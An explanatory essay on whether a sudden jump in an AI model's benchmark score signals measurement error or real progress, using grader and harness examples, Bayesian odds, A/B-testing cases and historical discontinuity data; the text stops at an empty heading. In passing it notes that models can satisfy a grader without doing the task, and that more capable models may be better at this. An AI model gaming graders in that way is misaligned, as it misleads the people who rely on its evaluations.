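# Should a Sudden Jump in a Model's Measured Capability Count as Evidence of Error?

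## What counts as a jump, and what could be wrong with it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a model on the tasks and report a score, most often the percentage of tasks it solved. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a simple method in which developers split their data in two, train models on one part by any means they like, and rank the finished models on the other.

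Benchmark scores have influenced the direction of AI for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI funding. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, which started the current era of deep learning.

Scores usually rise gradually as new models come out. Occasionally a score is far above the trend, and observers have to decide whether the system improved that much or the measurement went wrong. A system's measured capability is its score on one test under stated conditions. That is different from what the system can do, and most of the trouble with jumps comes from mistaking the score for the ability itself.

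### How a score comes about

Suppose a benchmark has 100 bookkeeping tasks. Each task consists of a company's ledger, as a data file, and a question with one numerical answer, such as how much the company owed its suppliers on 31 March. The benchmark tests a large language model, a program trained on text that can only produce text by itself. It therefore needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Here the harness opens the file, runs the calculations the model requests, returns the results, and stops the attempt when time runs out. A grader then compares the model's final figure with an answer key. The grader here is a few lines of code, but other benchmarks use a person or a second language model. If the grader passes 50 of the 100 answers, the score is 50%.

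That number describes the whole assembly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that anyone who tests an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, tests the harness and the model together. The number also depends on how evaluators combine the results. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts and about a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one, so evaluators could report the same performance as any of these three figures.

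Less visible choices in how a test is run can also change the score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, traces these choices from the wording of the prompt to the company that hosts the model. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, and Epoch AI's experiment counted failed requests as wrong answers. So two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark even if neither made an arithmetic error. The field has few settled practices for preventing this. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

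Some capability scores are lengths of time rather than percentages. The research group METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long human experts take on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people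 between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A jump is a departure from a trend

Suppose that five successive releases of a model score 31, 32, 43, 44 and 50 on the bookkeeping benchmark. The best straight line through these scores rises five points per release and comes within three points of each score. It predicts 55 for the sixth release. A score of 58 would need no explanation, but a score of 79 would be a jump, which is a score well above the range expected from the earlier trend and its usual scatter.

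Five scores determine a line only loosely, so the trend is less certain than the three-point misses make it look. The standard formula for predicting one further point gives a 95% range of roughly 43 to 67. A score of 79 is clearly outside that range, so it counts as well above the trend. A score of 65 would not, even though it is ten points above the line. The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues, which five scores cannot establish.

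Some of the scatter occurs because many benchmarks are small. Epoch AI ran one model under various prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%, differences that were not statistically significant. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, the standard error is about three points, so a six-point gap between two models can easily be due to chance.

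The other difficulty is that points are uneven units. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability *C* and a benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The slope α is steep when the tasks are about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D*. With α set to 1, a model that improves from half a unit below that difficulty to half a unit above it goes from 38% to 62%. Improving from two units above to three, also a one-unit gain, raises the score only from 88% to 95%. The same progress can therefore produce a large score gain on one test and a small one on another. Near the top, the test approaches saturation, where the best systems solve nearly everything and the score no longer bounds their ability.

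Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to put all the models on one scale. On that scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Calling a gain a jump requires a trend like this, with a stated interval. The method assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but adopt for simplicity. The right trend also depends on the measure. METR finds that time horizons grow exponentially, so a doubling from two hours to four may be exactly on trend.

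People use the word for three different comparisons:

- Between two model releases, nearly everything may change at once: the model's size, its training data, the training method, and often the harness too. Most public arguments concern jumps of this kind, and they are the hardest to explain.
- Between two sizes or two training stages of a model, researchers keep the recipe fixed and vary one ingredient. Sharp rises here gave the field the term "emergent abilities", for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that the trend in the smaller ones did not predict.
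- Between two tests of the same model, nothing in the model has changed, so the difference must come from the test or from chance. It may reveal an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test got out of a model and what the same model can do under better conditions.

The last comparison works only if the model really is the same. Hosting companies sometimes compress or misconfigure a model, and *Best Practice* (2026) warns that overall scores alone may not reveal this. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes.

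### Three senses of "error"

The score of 79 is 24 points above the line. People who suspect an error in it may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the number is wrong, in the sense that the stated tasks and scoring rule, correctly applied, would have given a different score. Suppose the grader passes any reply that contains the right figure, and the sixth release often lists several candidate figures. If it passed 24 tasks that way without committing to the right one, its correct score is 55 and there is no jump.

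Or they may mean that the number is right but credited to the wrong cause. Suppose the grader is sound and the sixth release solved 79 tasks. But the old harness stopped every attempt after ten minutes, and 24 of the ledgers are too long to process in that time. Before testing the sixth release, the evaluator raised the limit to an hour. Someone then reruns the fifth release with the longer limit, and it scores 74. The longer limit therefore accounts for 24 of the 29 points between 50 and 79, and the new model accounts for five, which is the gain the trend predicted. The score of 79 is correct, but the claim that the new model is 29 points better is false, and rechecking the sixth release's answers would not have exposed that.

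Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case in which a newer model outscored its predecessor at writing database queries. The newer model tended to add a clause that caps the number of rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

The remaining possibility is that the measured gain is correct and the model achieved it legitimately, but the gain does not carry over to other tasks. Suppose the 24 extra tasks all require converting foreign currencies, a skill the sixth release has and the fifth lacked. The model did improve, but a firm that trades in one currency will hardly notice. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay from 2026, raises this ambiguity about a sudden 20-point gain on a 300-problem mathematics benchmark, which could reflect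 a real acceleration in mathematical skill or a single missing aptitude that had blocked 60 similar problems. The total is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at which problems the model newly solved.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test contains only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A wider margin of error doesn't account for a test that covers the wrong material, and neither does repeating the test. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of the ability that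 people take it to measure.

A jump can be wrong in more than one of these senses. If a model memorized the answers to 24 tasks, the grader correctly passed its answers, but the gain did not come from skill and will not reappear on new tasks.

People tend to suspect the high score because it is the surprising one. In the time-limit example, though, the misleading score was the fifth release's 50, which was correct under the old conditions but a poor guide to what that model could do. The 79 was the sounder score. Anthropic gives a real example from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where the key read "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a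 less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic now assumes that if a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

### What produces jumps, and two ways to respond

Several processes can put a score far above its trend, and more than one can operate at once:

- A scoring rule that gives no credit for partly right answers can hold a score near zero while a model improves, and then release the accumulated gain all at once.
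- Training can pass a real threshold, after which a model does something that it could not do before.
- When only a few tasks are hard enough to test the best models, success on two or three more of them can move the estimate a long way.
- Test questions or answers can leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination.
- A grader can pass wrong answers, or a model can find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task.
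- A new harness, a larger time allowance or better instructions can bring out ability that earlier tests missed.

Only some of these are measurement artifacts, meaning features of the score that come from how it was measured rather than from the system. Finding a real threshold is a discovery about the model. A better harness is harder to classify because users benefit from it too, and the only mistake is crediting the model with the harness's contribution.

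People who see a jump tend to take one of two positions. The first is that surprising results are usually mistakes, which data analysts call Twyman's law, so the right first response is to look for the fault. Anthropic follows a version of this and does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. This habit is reasonable because many things can go wrong between the task and the published figure.

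The other position holds that in a fast-moving field the same habit makes observers late in recognizing real gains. Anthropic notes that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, went from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Anyone who discounted each new high as a probable mistake would have underestimated the models all year. Relying on familiar tests can also lead observers to underestimate a model. The software firm Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the firm's own tests, built on single-attempt coding problems, did not register gains on longer and more complex work. Confirming a high score also takes time, and Ho and colleagues report that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. An observer who waits for every high score to be confirmed may get the confirmation when the test no longer separates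 the strongest models.

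## How far a surprising score should change an observer's mind

Two careful people can disagree about whether a benchmark score of 79 is an error when the trend predicted 55. One thinks that faulty tests are common and leaps in ability are rare, and the other thinks the reverse. Probability theory gives a way to combine estimates of how common each is with the score.

### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, named after the media researcher Tony Twyman, is that surprising results are usually mistakes. It holds because most quantities change slowly, while mistakes can be any size. If a company's count of users doubles overnight, its software has probably started to log every visit twice, because logging faults happen occasionally and real overnight doublings almost never do. The law matters little for ordinary changes, so if the count rises by 1%, the company probably has 1% more users.

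Much of the evidence for the law comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls challenging many extreme results at Microsoft and Airbnb, and finding a fault that invalidated the result "probably 9 out of 10 times". This figure is an estimate from memory, and it covers only the results that Kohavi found suspicious enough to challenge.

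Kohavi's worked example is a test in which Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software, changed a button on one of its own pages from "Get Started" to "Watch a demo". Over 44 days, 0.91% of 22,208 visitors clicked the old button and 1.59% of 22,129 clicked the new one, a rise of 75%. Comparable changes to buttons had produced rises of 3% to 6%. If the true rise was 5%, a test of this size had only a 7.3% chance of detecting it. Kohavi simulated 10,000 such tests, and those that reached statistical significance showed an average rise of 23%, 4.6 times the true rise. He also noticed that Optimizely's page still had the old button, which is odd if the company believed the result.

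The published figures make a mistake in the data or the write-up more likely than the lucky draw Kohavi suspected. They imply about 200 clicks on the old button and 350 on the new one, a gap of more than six standard errors. Chance alone almost never produces a gap that wide, and a small true effect with some luck on top would not produce it either. The gap is also inconsistent with the published significance level of 0.02, which corresponds to only a little over two standard errors. More visitors would have reduced the role of luck but would not have corrected a wrong count.

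*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which suspicion of a surprising result exposed a bug. The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, tested a donation box with round corners instead of square ones and got an estimated effect of −15%. Its staff thought this implausibly large and asked an outside statistician to look. The statistician noticed that the two groups were unequal in size. A bug had made the round-cornered group's share of the data drift between 50% and 100% during the test, when it should have stayed at 50%.

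A surprising result that looks like an error is sometimes real. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, describes a 2012 test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that lengthened advertisements' headlines by adding the first line of the text below. Within hours, unusually high revenue triggered an automatic alert, which usually means a serious bug, such as billing twice. This time revenue really had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the result held up in repeated tests over a long period. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change brings a gain that large only once every few years.

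An observer can't assume that the figure of nine in ten holds for AI. Kohavi and his co-authors, who have reviewed thousands of web experiments, report that the effects are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. These experiments test small changes to mature products, so a genuine rise of 50% is very rare. A new AI model may differ from the last one in nearly every respect, and the best scores on SWE-bench Verified doubled within a year, so genuine jumps are more common in AI than on web pages. Gross errors may be more common too, since large web companies run their experiments on standard platforms with automatic alarms, while AI testers often assemble each harness and grader by hand. The proportion of errors among striking AI scores could therefore be well below nine in ten, or close to it.

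### Putting the two explanations on one scale

Let *G* stand for a real gain of this size, *E* for a gross error, and *S* for the score. A gross error here is any fault large enough to produce the jump, whether it makes the number wrong or credits the model with an improvement that came from somewhere else. A gain confined to one kind of task counts as real, so this calculation cannot settle whether the gain carries over. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

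P(*G* | *S*) / P(*E* | *S*) = [P(*G*) / P(*E*)] × [P(*S* | *G*) / P(*S* | *E*)]

The left side is the odds of a real gain against a gross error, given the score. The first factor on the right is the ratio of their base rates, or how often real gains happen in general compared with gross errors. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the score is if the gain is real than if it comes from a gross error.

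Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of new releases make a real gain this large and 5% of tests contain a gross error. A real gain would produce a score like this one 80% of the time. A gross error would do so only 30% of the time, because many errors lower a score or raise it by some other amount. Multiplying gives 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for a real gain and 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 for a gross error, so the odds between them are close to 1 to 1.

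Before the score, the odds were 5 to 2 against a real gain. The likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7, moved them to about even. The score was therefore evidence for a real gain, and the observer is still undecided only because gross errors were more common to begin with.

There is also a third explanation, that nothing unusual happened: the model improved on trend, the test was sound, and chance did the rest. In this example, that explanation starts at 93%. Suppose it had one chance in 2,000 of producing a score of 79. The observer's probabilities then change as follows:

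| Explanation | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain of this size | 2% | 51% |
| Gross error | 5% | 48% |
| Nothing unusual | 93% | 1% |

A jump can therefore make both error and real progress far more probable, and the dull explanation that was the favorite before less probable. In that sense almost any large jump is evidence of error, and an observer who sees one has good reason to check. It favors error over progress only if the score is more likely given error than given progress. The details of a result can change which explanation is favored. If the sixth release in the bookkeeping example matched the answer key on ten tasks where the key was wrong, that match would be far more likely with a leaked key than with skill at bookkeeping.

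Now suppose that someone repeats the test on held-out questions, which the developers and the public have never seen, and the model scores high again. If this would happen 90% of the time after a real gain and 10% after an error, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds of a real gain, which were about 1 to 1, rise to nearly 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. If the high score does not return, the probability of a real gain falls to about 11%. A repeat is this informative only if it could expose the error. If the tester reuses the old questions and the old grader, a faulty grader will mark the same wrong answers correct again, so the high score will return under either explanation and the odds will not change.

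These inputs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. In the table below, each row after the first changes one input and keeps the others. The percentages leave out the explanation that nothing unusual happened.

| Input changed | Real gain, after the score | Real gain, after a successful repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 91% |
| Real gains this large in 0.2% of releases | 10% | 49% |
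| Real gains this large in 10% of releases | 84% | 98% |
| Gross errors in 20% of tests | 21% | 71% |
| A gross error yields such a score 3% of the time | 91% | 99% |

Someone who puts the chance of a real jump at 1 in 500 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 will draw opposite conclusions from the same score, and both will be reasoning correctly. How often AI progress really jumps is a question of fact that arguing about the particular score will not settle. The chance that a test fault would produce this particular score matters as much. Even if test faults are common, few of them may add 24 points and no more. The fact that tests often break is a reason to doubt the score only to the extent that they break in ways that would produce it.

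*Strong evidence is common*, an essay on the effective altruism forum, argues that very large likelihood ratios are an everyday matter. If a stranger says "I can juggle", most people rightly go from thinking it unlikely to being nearly sure. The essay also warns that working through Bayes' rule explicitly may bias people toward middling values, which is a fair concern about giving a repeat a likelihood ratio of 9. But if an engineer finds a line of code that marked every blank answer as correct, and the score falls back to 55 once the line is removed, no plausible base rate would make the jump likely to be real. Observers who start with a low probability of error should look for strong evidence like this and take it fully into account when they find it.

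A result that is almost certainly not luck can still come from a gross error. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues consider a web experiment with nearly three million users and a true effect of 55%. If the experiment measured that effect correctly, the odds of chance matching it would be less than one in a thousand trillion. They write that this would convince them even if they had initially given such an effect a one-in-a-million chance of being real. But if one experiment in 10,000 has a bug that creates a false effect of that size, the bug is a hundred times more probable than the real effect, and adding another three million users would not change that. The same applies to a benchmark with a hundred thousand questions and a broken grader. Once luck is ruled out, an observer's confidence in a rare gain is still limited by how rare gross errors are.

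### When a bigger jump deserves more doubt, and when less

Doubt should grow with the size of a jump if large real gains become rare faster than large errors do, and shrink if large errors become rare faster. What Twyman's law seems to imply, that a larger jump deserves more doubt, is therefore true only in some cases.

On a scale without a ceiling, such as the common capability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, a model's observed distance above the trend is its real distance plus the measurement error. Even if both are usually about one unit or less, with small values equally common in each, they may differ in their tails, meaning the probability of values far from the center. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve, a value more than six units above the center turns up about once in a billion draws. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like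 a bell curve near the center, it turns up about once in 200.

The table gives the average real departure that an observer should infer from an observed one, under three assumptions about the tails.

| Observed departure | Both normal | Progress normal, error Student-t | Progress Student-t, error normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 units | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 units | 3.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
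| 10 units | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

If error and progress are both normally distributed, the observer always credits the model with half of the departure from the trend. If only error has a heavy tail, the inferred gain stops growing at around four units and then shrinks, so a model that scored ten units above the trend gets less credit than one that scored two units above it. This is the clearest case of Twyman's law. If only progress has a heavy tail, the law fails, and the observer should take the largest jumps nearly at face value while remaining skeptical of modest ones. When only one of the two has a heavy tail, it becomes the more likely explanation as the jump grows, because a very large value is nearly impossible under a normal distribution but only rare under a heavy-tailed one.

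Anthony O'Hagan analyzed this effect in a 1979 paper on outlier rejection. He considered calculations that combine several pieces of information, one of which disagrees sharply with the rest. With normal distributions, the result is always a compromise, however absurd the disagreement. With suitable heavy-tailed distributions, the outlier ends up having no influence on the result. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the later theory and caution that its results cover fairly simple models and do not begin to address the complexity of those statisticians routinely use. The table is therefore a guide only to the direction of the effect, not to the size of any correction.

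Data from web experiments show that heavy-tailed progress is a real possibility. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) point to evidence of heavy tails at Bing, Facebook and eBay. They note that much of Bing's total improvement comes from a handful of unusually successful ideas, although the product is mature. They fit the true effects at Bing with a Student-t distribution whose tail is heavier than the one in the table, and conclude that analysts should discount small measured effects severely and very large ones hardly at all. With their figures, a measured improvement of 0.15% in a typical Bing experiment implies a true improvement of about 0.14%, while a normal distribution with roughly the same spread would imply only about 0.06%.

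Kohavi found that most of the extreme results he challenged, some of them at the same company, were wrong, while Azevedo and colleagues advise trusting extreme results more than ordinary ones. The two seem to conflict because they count different things as error. Azevedo and colleagues model only the scatter that comes from sampling users, which has a thin tail when there are millions of them. They don't model bugs such as double billing or a faulty assignment of users. Their advice therefore applies to results that have already passed a check for bugs, while Kohavi's caution applies to results that haven't. A new AI score usually belongs with Kohavi's cases. Once several teams have reproduced it with their own software, it is closer to the ones Azevedo and colleagues describe.

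In the remaining case, both tails are heavy. This is probably the most realistic case for AI, because test faults range from trivial to total and real progress may include occasional leaps. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, use the same mathematics to study what happens to true value when someone selects for a high value of a flawed measure. They too write the measure as true value plus independent error. If both parts are normally distributed, the highest measured values usually contain much of both. If both have equally heavy tails, the highest values are almost entirely true value or almost entirely error, with even odds. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, selecting ever harder on the measure eventually yields no more true value than not selecting at all.

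If a 24-point jump is equally likely to be mostly real or almost entirely error, the average inferred gain is about 12 points. But 12 is one of the least likely answers, because the model probably gained either most of the 24 points or almost none of them. Instead of settling on the average, the observer does better to keep both possibilities open until a check rules one out.

Readers of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that true value and error are rarely independent, and Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the reassuring results fail because the error, though light-tailed, vanishes whenever the true value is unusually high, so extreme measurements come only from mediocre cases with large errors. In AI tests, true capability and error are more likely to rise together, because a more capable model may be better at finding ways to satisfy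 a grader without doing the task. An observer who finds such an exploit has explained part of the score and still has to work out how much remains without it.

### Luck, and reports that people choose because they are striking

Chance is a minor suspect for a jump of 24 points on 100 tasks. For smaller jumps it matters more, and people routinely misjudge it. The usual safeguard is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, show that software vendors and authors of textbooks often read a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the result is a fluke. That confuses the probability of the result, given no effect, with the probability of no effect, given the result. The second quantity is the false positive risk, and it depends on how many of the tested ideas work:

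false positive risk = *απ* / (*απ* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *π*))

Here *π* is the share of tests with no real effect, *α* is the chance that such a test passes the threshold anyway, and 1 − *β* is the power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. About 8% of the Airbnb search team's ideas succeeded. If the team ran 1,000 tests, each with 80% power and a one-sided threshold of 0.025, 64 of the 80 ideas that work would pass, along with 23 of the 920 that do not. The false positive risk, the share of apparent successes that are false, would be 23 out of 87, or 26%. With 20% power, only 16 of the working ideas would pass, along with the same 23 false positives, and the risk would rise to 59%.

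The same benchmark score can be solid evidence that an AI model improved but weak evidence of a jump, because the formula gives very different results depending on what counts as "no effect". If the claim is only that a new model beats its predecessor, a high share of such claims are true to begin with. If that share is 80%, the false positive risk is under 1% with the same threshold and 80% power. If the claim is that the model is well above the trend, true cases are much rarer and the risk may resemble Airbnb's.

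Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. When two models are each tested once on GPQA-Diamond, a six-point gap can easily be due to chance, and a difference must exceed about eight points to be significant. If the newer model is really two points better, its measured lead must be at least four times its true lead to pass that threshold. Such exaggeration can occur without any cheating or mistakes.

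In the 2026 study that describes the Wikimedia case, Kohavi and colleagues tried to measure such an exaggeration. Biswas, Abell and Chacko had reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a button raised clicks by 55%. Their test had 919 visits, with roughly 32 clicks on the original button and 53 on the rounded one. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the website of a SeaWorld theme park and on two Norwegian shopping sites, each time with over two thousand times as many users. The estimated rises were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically distinguishable from zero. They calculate that if the true effect was 2%, the original test had a 3% chance of detecting it, and a detection would have exaggerated it about 28 times. They had also asked for predictions while the two Norwegian tests were still running. Among 87 people with experience of such tests, the median prediction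 was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. The respondents volunteered and nobody had checked their accuracy, so the poll is weak evidence about buttons, but it shows how an observer can set a base rate before a striking result can influence it.

A related test is to imagine the studies in reverse order. Kohavi and colleagues ask whether anyone would have believed a study of 919 visits that found a 55% effect if three experiments with millions of users had already found almost nothing. An observer can apply the same test to a benchmark score by imagining that the scores on five other tests, which fit the trend, came out before the jump.

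Most people hear about a score because someone found it striking enough to pass on. This selection does not by itself change the odds between a real gain and a gross error, because the calculation already takes the high score as given and high scores of both kinds attract attention. It does mean that the published gain is probably too large, for the same reason that statistically significant results tend to overstate effect sizes. The odds do change when the published score is the best of several attempts, because each attempt is another chance for an error.

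The odds in the invented example were about even, but they change if the tester ran the sixth release under five different prompts and harness settings and published only the highest score. The model is the same in all five runs, so the base rate of a real gain is still 2%, and such a gain would almost certainly show up in at least one run. If faults strike each setting independently, the chance that at least one run shows a false jump rises from 1.5% to about 7%. The odds are then between 3 and 4 to 1 against a real gain, although the score is still 79. Kohavi raises the same concern about Optimizely, which appears from its own account to have tested more than one page. If the tester discloses the number of tests, a standard correction for luck alone divides the significance threshold by that number, so ten pages call for 0.005 instead of 0.05.

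Testers may also look harder for faults that lower a score than for faults that raise it. A developer whose model scores 42% when the team expected more has a strong reason to read the transcripts and repair the grader, as Anthropic's researcher did with CORE-Bench. There is less reason to look when a model scores 79% and the team expected 55%. If testers usually behave this way, they will correct most of the faults that lower scores before publication and leave in more of the faults that raise them. Gross errors would then be more common among published jumps than among tests in general, so an observer estimating the base rate needs to know whether the tester searched for faults before or after seeing the score.

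## How often AI progress really jumps

The odds that a jump is a real gain rather than a gross error depend heavily on how often real gains of that size occur. Some evidence on this comes from the history of other technologies and from the scores of AI models since 2021.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for abrupt progress in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came compared with the earlier trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the new record is 95 years early. A jump counted as substantial if it came at least ten years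 early and as large if it came at least 100. Many of the trends were too patchy to extrapolate with confidence, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, and called it robust if it did.

They found 88 substantial jumps, of which 14 were both large and robust. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, and 26 of the 38 trends had none.

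These trends are not a random sample. According to AI Impacts (2019), the group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Because its researchers were looking for jumps, they treat their rate as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. But that bound covers only jumps equal to a century of progress. Smaller jumps are more common, and a benchmark score that arrived two years early would astonish most people in AI. As a base rate for AI, the 1.4% figure is therefore biased upward by the choice of trends and downward by the strict threshold.

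Two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a substantial jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was based on two years of results.

Narrow measures jumped more often than broad ones. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the 16 trends tracking one feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a narrow record can jump while the technology behind it improves steadily. Airplanes had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough to compete for the record. Once they could, the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled. People could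 have predicted this jump from the speed and range of airplanes, but not from earlier crossing records.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the observer extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, it arrived about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following an even steeper curve, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

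### Outlier, step or change of slope

The ship *Great Eastern* and a superconductor reported in 1987 were both far above the trend when they first appeared, but later progress differed. It apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material superconducted at over 90 kelvin, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year from then on.

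It is hard to tell from the first high score what kind of jump has occurred. Suppose an index has risen by five points per release, from 100 to 120 over five releases, and the sixth release scores 135 instead of the expected 125. If 135 is an outlier, later scores will return to the old trend. If it is a lasting step up, they will keep the extra ten points and again rise by five points per release. If the slope has changed, they will keep rising by 15 points per release.

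| Release | Old trend | Outlier | Step up | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 125 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 7 | 130 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| 8 | 135 | 135 | 145 | 165 |
| 9 | 140 | 140 | 150 | 180 |

If scores had no scatter, the seventh release would be enough to tell the patterns apart. If they scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of four points, an observer who chooses between an outlier and a step by picking the better fit will be wrong about 11% of the time after one further release, 4% after two and 1.5% after three. A step and a change of slope are equally hard to tell apart after one further release, but the error rate falls to about 0.3% after two because the lines diverge. These figures assume that the observer knows the old trend exactly, so real cases take longer.

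A smaller change of slope is harder to notice at first. If the pace doubles from five points per release to ten, the sixth release scores 130, which is well within the usual scatter. A chart of record scores only also doesn't show scores falling back after an outlier, because a record never falls. For the outlier column, it would stay at 135 until the ninth release.

In the historical data, jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a substantial jump, and in 14 of those the growth rate changed sharply at the same time as a jump. Grace found only one other trend with a sharp change in growth rate, and that change didn't coincide with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, anyone who has confirmed that a jump is real should expect faster progress afterward.

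### One scale for many benchmarks

Looking for such patterns in AI requires a measure that lasts longer than a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continually updated version of the common scale that Ho and colleagues built. Epoch AI compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players, except that benchmarks get ratings as well as models.

Models that took more than one test link the benchmarks together. Suppose model A takes only an easy benchmark and scores 50%. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model C takes only the hard one and scores 73%. If both S-shaped curves have a slope of 1, B is two units above A, the hard benchmark is one unit above B, and C is one unit above the hard benchmark. C is therefore four units above A, although they never took the same test. In practice nobody knows the slopes, so the fit has to estimate them too,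 and Epoch AI normally requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

AI Impacts' method of counting years also works on the 17 models that set a record on this index between December 2021 and December 2025. GPT-3.5 made the largest leap. It came in March 2022, roughly 11 months ahead of the early pace of about eight points a year. GPT-4 scored seven points higher than GPT-3.5 but came a year later, slightly behind that pace. The early scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's error range for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. Even so, no leap came close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required, which would be more than 80 points at the early pace. The record rose by 50 points over the whole four years.

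### The change of pace in 2024

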